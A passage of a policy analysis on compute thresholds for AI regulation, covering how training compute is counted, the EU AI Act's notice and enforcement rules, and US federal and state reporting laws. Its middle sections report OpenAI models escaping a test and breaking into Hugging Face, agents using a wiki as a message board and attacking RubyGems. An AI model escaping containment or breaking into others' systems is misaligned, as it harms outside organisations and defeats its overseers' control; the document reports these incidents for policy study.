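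**Distillation and reward models.** In distillation, a small student model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI and co-authors from Google DeepMind. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train the teacher and the compute used to train reward models, which score attempts during reinforcement learning.

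Casper and colleagues would count a teacher model's training compute toward the total for the student model that learns from it. They criticise DeepSeek for reporting that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop without including the cost of R1, the stronger model V3 partly learned from. In response to such proposals, Erben and colleagues say that nobody knows how to convert a teacher's training compute into a share of the student's abilities. The same compute could also be counted many times, since a teacher with ten students would appear in ten totals. Leaving out the teacher's compute does more harm when the developer keeps the teacher to itself than when the teacher is on the market and has its own report.

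**Safety work.** The Commission doesn't count compute used for tests that don't improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Casper and colleagues would also exempt training whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, so that a compute limit never discourages it. Erben and colleagues oppose this because safety training often improves capabilities too. Their position seems better for a reporting law. Training a model to refuse criminal requests usually takes little compute, so counting it should rarely discourage developers from doing it, while an exemption would lead to disputes about the purpose of each training stage.

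The table applies three of these approaches to an invented project, in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Activity | Compute | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Generating private synthetic text | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Abandoned experiments | 2.0 | – | – | 2.0 |
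| Training the teacher | 8.0 | – | – | 8.0 |
| Training the reward model | 0.2 | – | – | 0.2 |
| Safety tests | 0.3 | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **19.0** | **7.5** | **8.5** | **18.7** |

The largest total is two and a half times the smallest, even though everyone agrees on which computations the chips performed. That difference is much larger than a 30% measurement error.

A broad count is harder to game and more closely reflects the compute used to develop the model. But its boundaries are vague, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. Basic research may contribute to several later models, and a developer can't always know before training begins which experiments it will use. A narrow count is easier to forecast and check, which matters when a report is due early in a project.

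Casper and colleagues propose that developers submit itemised accounts listing their activities, the compute and cost of each, and the reasons for any estimate or exemption. The authority would then see the compute used for a teacher model, whose outputs are used to train another model, even if the law left it out of the total. They also propose a separate threshold for development cost. A developer that buys outputs from another company's model may not know how much compute they took, but it will know how much it paid for them.

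### When two runs are one run

Counting training compute also requires deciding which stages of training belong to the same model. Developers pause runs, branch them, combine the results and keep updating models after release. If each stage counted as a new model, hardly any would reach a reporting threshold.

The Commission starts the count with the large pre-training run. Anything the developer later does to that model, or has others do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. Two runs count as one model if the second continues from the weights (the trained parameter values) that the first produced. A model's compute total can therefore only grow, and a model released below the limit can cross it through later updates. Two runs that each start from scratch are presumably separate models, even if the same team ran both on the same data.

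When a developer merges several models by averaging or otherwise combining their weights, the Commission counts the compute used to train all of them. Erben and colleagues add a rule against counting the same compute twice. Suppose two models started from the same base, which took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each was then trained with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding their totals gives 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the training used only 9 × 10^24 because the base was trained once.

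For mixture-of-experts models assembled from existing models, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component. They concede that this could hide compute and say regulators should switch to adding up the components if developers exploit it. This is a good reason to prefer the Commission's rule from the start, because an authority that waits for evidence of abuse has to find it in totals that are too low from counting only the largest component.

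When another firm modifies a model, the Commission treats that firm as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to take more than 10^25 FLOP. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the new one is presumed to be one too, and the second firm has to notify the Commission. The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. It acknowledges that few modifications are likely to reach a third at present.

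If a firm building on another company's systemic-risk model doesn't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold for the compute the firm adds becomes a third of the EU limit, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is stricter than the usual test whenever the original was above the limit. Such firms therefore have a reason to ask for the original's training compute, and developers who want them as customers have a reason to publish it.

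These rules would catch the hypothetical splitting case from earlier, in which one subsidiary trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP and a sister company adds 0.6 × 10^26. If the sister company acts on the first one's behalf, both stages count toward one model, for a total of 1.4 × 10^26. If it is independent, it becomes a provider because it has added 75% of the original compute. Its total is also 1.4 × 10^26, since it must count the compute used to train the weights it started from.

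How smaller additions are treated depends on whether the second firm is really independent. The Commission decides this case by case and suggests looking at who controls the weights. Casper and colleagues would have the law define a developer to include several legal entities in a formal partnership. This definition is clearer, but it requires an agreement that an inspector can find. They also suggest that lawmakers could regulate developers or families of models instead of single models, which would avoid many arguments about where one model ends. But a firm with many small, unrelated models might then face duties meant for a large one.

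### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

Even an accurate total of training compute is a weaker guide to capability than it was when the EU drafted the AI Act. At that time, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of the total. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind give two main reasons for the change.

A threshold that adds all training operations together counts pre-training and reinforcement learning equally, even though some training compute now improves a model much more than the rest. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. o1 was probably GPT-4o with extra reinforcement learning and more computing time for each answer. The extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training, though this is an informed guess because OpenAI hasn't published the figures. Spending the same compute on further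 pre-training would probably have changed almost nothing.

Training compute doesn't include inference, the computation a model does when someone uses it. A model can reason for longer, try a problem many times, or use tools such as a web browser without adding to its training total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed threshold rules from the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none imposes a duty based on inference. It concludes that training thresholds are still useful for a first screening but can't govern AI without other rules.

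If a rule counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, the total will include its growth. The Epoch AI post reports that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, much faster than compute for pre-training. If that continued for long, reinforcement learning would make up most of the total. Even then, an operation in one kind of training wouldn't be equivalent to an operation in another. An authority could give some kinds more weight, but researchers don't yet know what the weights should be.

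Inference compute is harder to include in a threshold report than training compute. If the report is due before release, the developer can't yet know how much compute its customers will use, and two customers may use the same model very differently. Measuring inference compute would also mean monitoring individual use, which raises privacy problems that counting training compute does not.

Defenders of compute limits also point out that these methods work best on a model that is already strong. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model that improved from 45% to 68% on school mathematics problems after special training that added about 2% to its compute. But small models like this seem to lack the broad reasoning ability of larger ones. The Epoch AI post predicts that the most advanced capabilities will keep appearing in the models with the most compute. If so, most of the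 models that deserve a closer look will still cross a compute limit. A smaller model that becomes dangerous through heavy use of inference will not, so an authority also needs capability tests or the power to designate such models itself.

Moving the limit wouldn't fix this, because better algorithms are a reason to lower it and the growing number of large models is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU limit to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had asked for an update and that the Commission hadn't committed to one.

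Reinforcement learning also makes a total harder to check. A pre-training run is one long job on a known set of chips, and 6 × P × D estimates its compute well. Reinforcement learning mixes generating, scoring and updating, often with several models at once, and the formula covers only the updates. When two of these jobs share a chip, an inspector can't tell from the usage logs how much each one used. As developers do more reinforcement learning, honest estimates will probably differ more, and inspectors will find it harder to tell a careless error from a deliberate one.

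## The European Union's two-week notice

The EU requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a model's estimated compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 of the AI Act defines a systemic-risk model, and Article 52 sets out the procedure that follows. The duties fall on the "provider", which can be based anywhere. A provider is a firm or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

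The legal test in Article 51 is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that crosses the compute limit is presumed to have them, but the provider can try to rebut this. The Commission can change the limit without new legislation.

A provider has to meet the heavier duties as soon as its model has high-impact capabilities, even if the model is below the compute limit. But under the European Commission's current guidelines, the provider has to give notice only if the model crosses that limit or is a large enough modification of an existing systemic-risk model. The Commission could extend the notice requirement to very capable models below the limit by adding benchmark scores to the legal test.

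### When the two weeks begin

Article 52 requires the notice "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". The two weeks can therefore start on the day the model's cumulative training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations, or well before.

*Recital 112*, a passage of the Act's preamble on Mishcon de Reya's site, justifies the earlier start on the grounds that developers allocate their computing in advance. Early notice gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, time to prepare for the release. This matters most for open-source models, because safeguards may be harder to apply once anyone can download the model.

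The phrase "it becomes known" does not specify who must know or how certain they must be. In the Commission's view, a notice may be due before training ends if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the limit. The estimate that providers make before the large pre-training run can therefore start the two-week period.

In the earlier example of late filing, managers told staff not to work out the total until training had finished. On the Commission's reading, the two weeks began no later than March, when the firm committed to the run, because the test is what the developer could foresee. The developer might argue in court that "known" requires actual knowledge and that nobody at the firm had calculated the total. That defence seems weak, because the preamble assumes that developers plan ahead and the Act allows fines for negligence as well as intent.

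The rule is harder to apply when a training plan depends on early results. A developer might plan a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, with an option to extend it to 1.3 × 10^25 if those results look good. Whether a crossing is "reasonably likely" then depends on how often the firm takes up such options, and the firm has a reason to write the lower figure into its plan. The Commission would probably learn more from meeting minutes and chip reservations than from the plan.

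The notice can be short. It has to contain the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement, which the Commission takes to mean the estimated compute to two significant figures (such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP) and a description of how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations. The Commission doesn't ask for computer logs or an itemised account at this stage. That is reasonable for a firm reporting that it has crossed the threshold, but a firm that wrongly places itself below the threshold sends nothing, so the Commission has no calculation to check.

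### Arguing that the model is an exception

A provider can use its notice to dispute the classification, most naturally by arguing that the model isn't among the most advanced. It has to supply the evidence, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold and whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

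The standard for "most advanced" rises over time. The provider of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP can argue more strongly that it isn't a systemic-risk model once other developers have models above 10^26. Safeguards don't help this argument, because the Commission treats a dangerous model with good protections as a systemic-risk model whose provider is complying with the law.

Sending arguments doesn't suspend the duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it tells the provider. The provider has to notify again if the facts change substantially or the information turns out to have been wrong.

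This procedure gives firms a reason to file. In the earlier example, the duties cost 50 million and the chance of detection is 25%, so the penalty has to be at least 150 million. If a firm thinks it has a 40% chance of winning an exemption, filing costs it about 30 million on average, ignoring what it spends while it waits. Not filing costs it, on average, 25% of the sum of the penalty and the duties, so the penalty now has to be only 70 million. The calculation assumes that a firm caught hiding a model can't win the same exemption afterwards. The guidelines describe no route to an exemption for a firm designated after failing to notify, although a late notice could presumably still include arguments for one.

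### Designation and the public list

The Commission can also designate a model itself, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. To do so, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The provider's duties start when the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

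In the other situation, the provider has not sent a notice. The duties then apply from the day the model met the condition, and the Commission can also fine the provider. A firm that hid a model for a year has therefore also spent that year in breach of its duties to assess risks and secure the model. Backdating the duties can't make the firm carry out last year's tests, but it gives the Commission more breaches to penalise.

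No designation or fine for a missing notice appears to be public. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists neither in its timeline of the first six weeks of enforcement. In mid-October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) still described a different matter as the first test of the rules. This is weak evidence that everyone has filed, because the Commission could have settled some cases privately.

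Timing is part of the explanation. The notification duty began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission expected notices within two weeks for models that firms had trained or planned but not yet released. The Commission could designate models from that date but could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026. It said it would then fine providers that were not fully compliant, so a firm that had missed its deadline had most of a year to comply with little risk. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

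Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether a usable list is public. At a press briefing on 11 September 2026, after questions about OpenAI's agents, the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen. This suggests that no complete list was public, but doesn't prove it. A complete list would help expose unreported models, because researchers could compare it with their own estimates and ask about any that were missing. Without one, a firm that skips its notice risks little harm to its reputation, since customers can't tell it from a firm that filed.

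### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers are in Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101. *Article 91* lets it ask a provider for the documents that the Act requires and for any other information it needs to check compliance. In each request, the Commission must set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

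This power applies well below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP because it covers providers of any general-purpose model. The Commission's rough test for such a model is 10^23 FLOP plus the ability to generate text, speech, images or video. The Commission could therefore ask every provider with a model near the threshold for its total and the calculation behind it. This would achieve much of the effect of a duty to declare totals below the threshold, without a new law. A manager who had entered a false rate of chip use in the firm's records would then have to repeat it to the Commission or correct it.

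The European Commission's text of *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model, or have independent experts test it, and request access to the model, including its source code. Before using these powers to check compliance, the Office must find that the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient and consult a board of member-state representatives. Tests of what a model can do may cast doubt on a low compute figure, but they can't replace the computer logs. Neither article provides for officials to enter a data centre.

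Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to meet its duties or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen reports that the Commission usually holds talks with the provider first, and that the provider can use them to offer commitments, which the Commission then makes binding.

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose one for breaking the Act, for ignoring a request or for supplying false information, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The table uses the earlier formula to show how likely detection has to be for the maximum fine to make filing worthwhile, if the duties cost €50 million.

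| Worldwide turnover | Maximum fine | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| €500 million or less | €15 million | 77% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | 45% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 14% |
| €30 billion | €900 million | 5% |

The fine is therefore a serious threat to a large company and a weak one to a start-up with a big model and few sales. These amounts are also maximums, and the Commission can lower a fine because of commitments a company made under its code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. For firms that sell widely in Europe, losing access to the market may be the larger threat. If a company earns €2 billion a year there, a three-month withdrawal would reduce its revenue by about €500 million. But the Commission is unlikely to withdraw a model only for late paperwork, so this threat works best against firms whose models are also unsafe.

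### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU.

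Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the contents to the news site Euractiv. According to its article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked developers how they protect their models against theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of released models. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute, but Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects providers to have checked by now whether they meet the criteria for systemic risk.

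Accounts conflict on who received the safety questions. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients. Virkkunen named no companies, and told Euractiv that the request had not gone to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, reports that the requests went mainly to firms not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, and that the Commission wouldn't say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. Cornelißen's account fits Virkkunen's remark and seems more reliable than Huxiu's.

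Asking the silent firms first makes sense for an office with limited staff, because it raises the chance of detecting missed notices where they are most likely. Tax offices audit people who report low incomes for the same reason. But a firm on good terms with the Office may then answer fewer questions under a formal warning about false answers, and it is easier to give vague figures in informal talks.

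The Office seems willing to move from talks to formal questions. Virkkunen said in October that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into the systems of outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying the Euronews story, adds that the Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen listed closely match those of August, so these may not have been new letters.

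### Models that stay inside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. The incident exposed an older disagreement about whether the AI Act covers such models. If it doesn't, a developer could train one far above 10^25 FLOP and use it indefinitely without notifying anyone.

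The narrow reading relies on the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Act defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. On this reading, a model that no outsider has used has not been supplied to anyone. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, adds that Article 2(8) excludes such research from the Act's scope altogether. Huxiu accepts that there is a gap and blames lawmakers who pictured a finished product when they wrote the rules.

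The broad reading depends on how the company uses the model. The European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes the code of a company's paid chatbot could well qualify. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an earlier set of answers from the Commission, went further. It says that a provider that builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service can normally claim an exception for purely internal use, but not if the model poses systemic risk. Andrš concludes that companies can't assume a model is exempt just because they only use it internally.

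The broad reading seems stronger for models in regular use, and the narrow one for models under test. Calling a model a prototype becomes less convincing once a firm's engineers have relied on it every day for months. But a model that escapes halfway through a test may not be in service at all, and the Commission's 2024 answer concerns models that the provider has already put to work in a system. That answer rests on the Act's preamble, and the Commission's examples don't bind a court. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents.

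The dispute affects the two-week notice even before anyone uses the model. The notice can fall due during training, when no model is on the market, so the Act must cover some unreleased models. The Commission's guidelines on the first notices refer to firms training a model "with a view to" placing it on the market. On the narrow reading, the duty therefore depends on what the firm intends. A developer could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, avoid any formal decision about release until the model is finished, and claim that the two weeks began only then. The compute a firm uses is recorded in several places, but there may be no record of its intention to release until it chooses to make one. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a notice for any general-purpose model above the limit, regardless of the developer's plans.

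### What OpenAI reported, and when

The best-documented questions about late filing in the EU so far concern reports of serious incidents, which Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to send to the AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists these reports separately from threshold notices, although providers send both through the same secure platform. An incident report therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI notified the Commission of its models on time, but it gives some idea of how the Commission handles a question about delay.

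*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in and also disclosed it publicly. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Both accounts could be right if the blog post came out before OpenAI told the AI Office.

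The dispute over dates is sharper for another incident. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used DseWiki, a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that it had an incident report from OpenAI. Cornelißen writes that the Commission's spokesman refused to say when the report had arrived, and cites reporting by The Next Web that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before they confirmed it. Only OpenAI and the Commission know when OpenAI filed the report. It may have met the deadline if it filed as soon as its leaders knew, but it was probably late if it filed after going public.

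OpenAI filed no formal report for a third incident. Researchers revealed on 11 September that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A week later, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the AI Office knew of the attack and was in contact with the company, but had received no incident report. Euractiv adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a provider must report it. OpenAI may therefore have judged that the law didn't require a report, rather than trying to conceal the attack. The Commission has not publicly found a breach.

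A compute limit leaves less room for that kind of judgement, and a two-week maximum is firmer than "without undue delay". But the two weeks run from a date that usually only the provider can establish, and the Commission has so far treated the arrival date of a filing as confidential. If the Commission published the date of each threshold notice next to the model's name on the list, outsiders could at least compare it with the release date and identify notices that look late, such as one that arrived the week before a release, after months of training.

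## United States laws: a withdrawn federal order and three state acts

The US federal government required developers to report large AI models before the EU did, but the requirement lasted less than fifteen months. Three states have since passed acts with the same compute threshold. These acts mostly require developers to publish safety documents, and only New York and Illinois also require a filing that resembles a threshold report.

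### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA (Federal Register, 2023). The lower limit was included because some dangerous models are small, but it wouldn't have covered MegaSyn, which works with chemical molecules.

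Companies had to report their current and planned training, their security measures, who held the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. Cluster reports could reveal a model that its developer had kept quiet about, especially if a cloud company owned the chips. But Commerce's later draft rule set a high limit for clusters, 10^20 operations a second, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. That is about 100,000 H100 chips, which at 40% of peak speed would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. The hypothetical developer in the section on counting used only 40,000 H100 chips, so it would not have had to report its cluster, even though its 87-day run passed the limit for models.

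The reporting duties relied mainly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, according to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). The act gives the president power to require reports and records, inspect a company's books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The EU's rules for general-purpose models grant less extensive powers.

But the president can use these powers only to administer the act, which exists to prepare American industry for national defence. Commerce therefore had to present the reports as a study of the defence industry. In a draft rule published in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security argued that military manufacturers were adopting AI, so officials needed to know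 how many companies could build the most capable models and how reliable and secure those models were.

### What Commerce collected and what it planned

Commerce sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. By September, major developers and computing providers had sent their first answers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The names of the firms that answered and what they disclosed aren't public. They can't have reported many finished models above the limit, because Kumar and Manning estimated only two such models were publicly available in April 2025. The useful answers were probably about plans and safety tests.

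A survey reaches only the companies that officials already know about. The draft rule would have required companies to report every quarter, without being asked, what they had done in that quarter and what they planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them detailed questions, which they would have had 30 days to answer.

This schedule would have made late filing harder. The developer in the earlier example committed to its run in March but put off the calculation until August. Under this schedule, it would have had to include the run in its first-quarter report, because the run was planned for the following six months. Officials wouldn't have needed to establish the day the crossing "became known", but they would still have depended on the firm's account of its plans.

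The draft would also have required a company that had filed once and no longer met the conditions to confirm in seven further quarterly reports that nothing had changed. A company that secretly resumed large-scale training during that time would have had to lie in writing each quarter, which is riskier than saying nothing.

One weakness was the trigger, a single "training run" above 10^26 operations. A developer might have avoided it by splitting its work into two runs of 7 × 10^25 operations each, unless officials defined a run broadly enough to cover both.

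None of this took effect. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records, and Commerce had not issued a final rule by then. The state acts are more durable in that respect, because repealing them takes a legislature, while a president can revoke an executive order alone.

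### The three state acts

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to revise it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins date the signing to 7 July, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives 6 July. Capitol News Illinois reported that Pritzker signed it on a Monday, which fits 6 July.

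| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 |
| Authority | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency |
| Disclosure statement from large developers | None | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model; renewed every two years | Same, renewed every year |
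| Penalty for not filing the statement | – | $1,000 a day plus unpaid fees | $1,000 a day plus unpaid fees |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for other violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

### Who has to comply

All three acts define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's online copy of the California act, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model, or "initiated the training" of one, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power. The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording. A developer that plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations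 therefore qualifies as a frontier developer on the first day of training.

The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also covers anyone who initiates training, but leaves out the words about intention. The act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the limit, so a developer could argue that the law doesn't apply until the model's training total passes 10^26. A court might well reject this argument, because it would leave the word "initiates" with almost no effect.

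The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Moving work from pre-training to a later stage therefore doesn't keep a model under the limit. But the acts don't settle whether to count compute used for private synthetic data, abandoned experiments or a teacher model. In the invented project from the section on counting, the narrowest method gave 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the broadest 1.87 × 10^26. A developer in that position would naturally choose the narrow count and conclude that the acts don't cover it.

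New York's regulator can fix this itself because the act gives it broad power to make rules. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the act will apply, and whether outsiders can verify that it applies. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested similar criteria for judging triggers.

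The acts also differ on splitting. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group of persons "acting in concert". Both states could treat the two sister companies in the earlier example as one developer and add their compute together. SB 53 has no such definition, so California would have a harder case against them.

All three acts explicitly count affiliates' revenue. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a developer can't get below the threshold by moving its sales into a sister company. But investment doesn't count as revenue, and an investor without control isn't an affiliate, so a start-up could raise $5 billion, train a model far above the limit, and avoid the heavier duties until the January after its annual sales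 pass $500 million.

### When each state finds out

California doesn't require a notice when a model crosses the limit. Its main document is a transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish before or when it makes a new frontier model available to others. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. The report doesn't include the training compute, so a reader can't check how close the model was to the limit.

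Large developers must also publish a safety framework, even before they release a model. But the framework describes how the company handles its frontier models in general, so it doesn't have to change when the company starts training a new model. A developer that trains a model from March to August and releases it in December may tell the public nothing about it until December.

New York and Illinois come closer to requiring a threshold report. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement applies earlier than California's deployment rule, and potentially earlier than the EU's two-week deadline. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* rightly calls it a registration-style programme, because the statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and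 three contact people but does not identify the model.

As a result, the statement mainly gives notice of a developer's first frontier model. Once registered, the developer can train more models without filing again, unless something in the statement changes or its renewal falls due. But both authorities can ask for more information in the form. If they required the estimated compute of each model above or near the limit, a new model would be a material change, and the developer would have to update its statement.

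New York's act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A company that trains its first frontier model in Texas, with no staff or computers in New York, may not have to file its statement until it offers the model to New Yorkers, in which case New York would learn no earlier than California does.

Each authority must publish a list of the large developers that have filed. This could expose firms that should have registered and haven't, and so reduce the "null compliance" seen under New York's earlier AI rule. But the list doesn't name models, so a listed company could still have a model it hasn't reported.

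Filers also share the cost of running the scheme. Suppose it costs $6 million a year and the authority divides this equally among five companies. Each pays $1.2 million, and each would save $200,000 if the authority found a sixth that should have registered. This gives filers a small reason to report unregistered competitors, and they often know who is buying chips and hiring engineers.

### What a missing or false filing costs

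A company that doesn't file its statement owes $1,000 for each day of delay, plus the fees it should have paid. The same daily penalty applies if it gives false information and doesn't correct it. Both acts impose these penalties on anyone who develops "a large frontier model", a term neither act defines. Lawmakers presumably meant a frontier model from a large frontier developer, but a company's lawyers could exploit the mistake.

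New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones when a large developer fails to "publish or transmit" a required document. That wording may also cover the disclosure statement, in which case a first failure to file would cost much more than the daily rate alone. Gluck's chart of the act also lists court orders as a remedy, but the amendments provide only for monetary penalties. As the earlier calculations showed, fines of this size deter a firm only if it is almost certain it will be caught or has little to gain by hiding.

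These larger penalties apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must still publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three acts do not cover it. Its compliance depends on goodwill, or on some other law that an attorney general could invoke.

The acts may also fail to prohibit understating compute. They prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A compute total is not obviously a statement about such a risk. A developer that publishes a figure of 9 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that took 1.1 × 10^26 may therefore have broken no rule about false statements, although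 it has breached any duty to file that the true figure triggered.

### Models in internal use, and the Illinois audits

The state acts are clearer than EU law about models that developers never release. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries could be the first sign an authority gets that an unreleased model exists. They are confidential and exempt from public-records laws.

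Developers in California can switch to another reasonable schedule for sending summaries by informing the state, while New York and Illinois must agree to the change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises clients to consider asking New York for less frequent summaries. A company that postpones its assessment has nothing to summarise and so nothing to send, but it may then be breaking its own safety framework, which must cover internal use and which the company must follow.

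The rules for incident reports guard better against this kind of delay. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period can start when a developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so managers can't postpone the deadline by refusing to reach a conclusion. A similar rule for compute would start the period when the developer has the records it needs to calculate the total.

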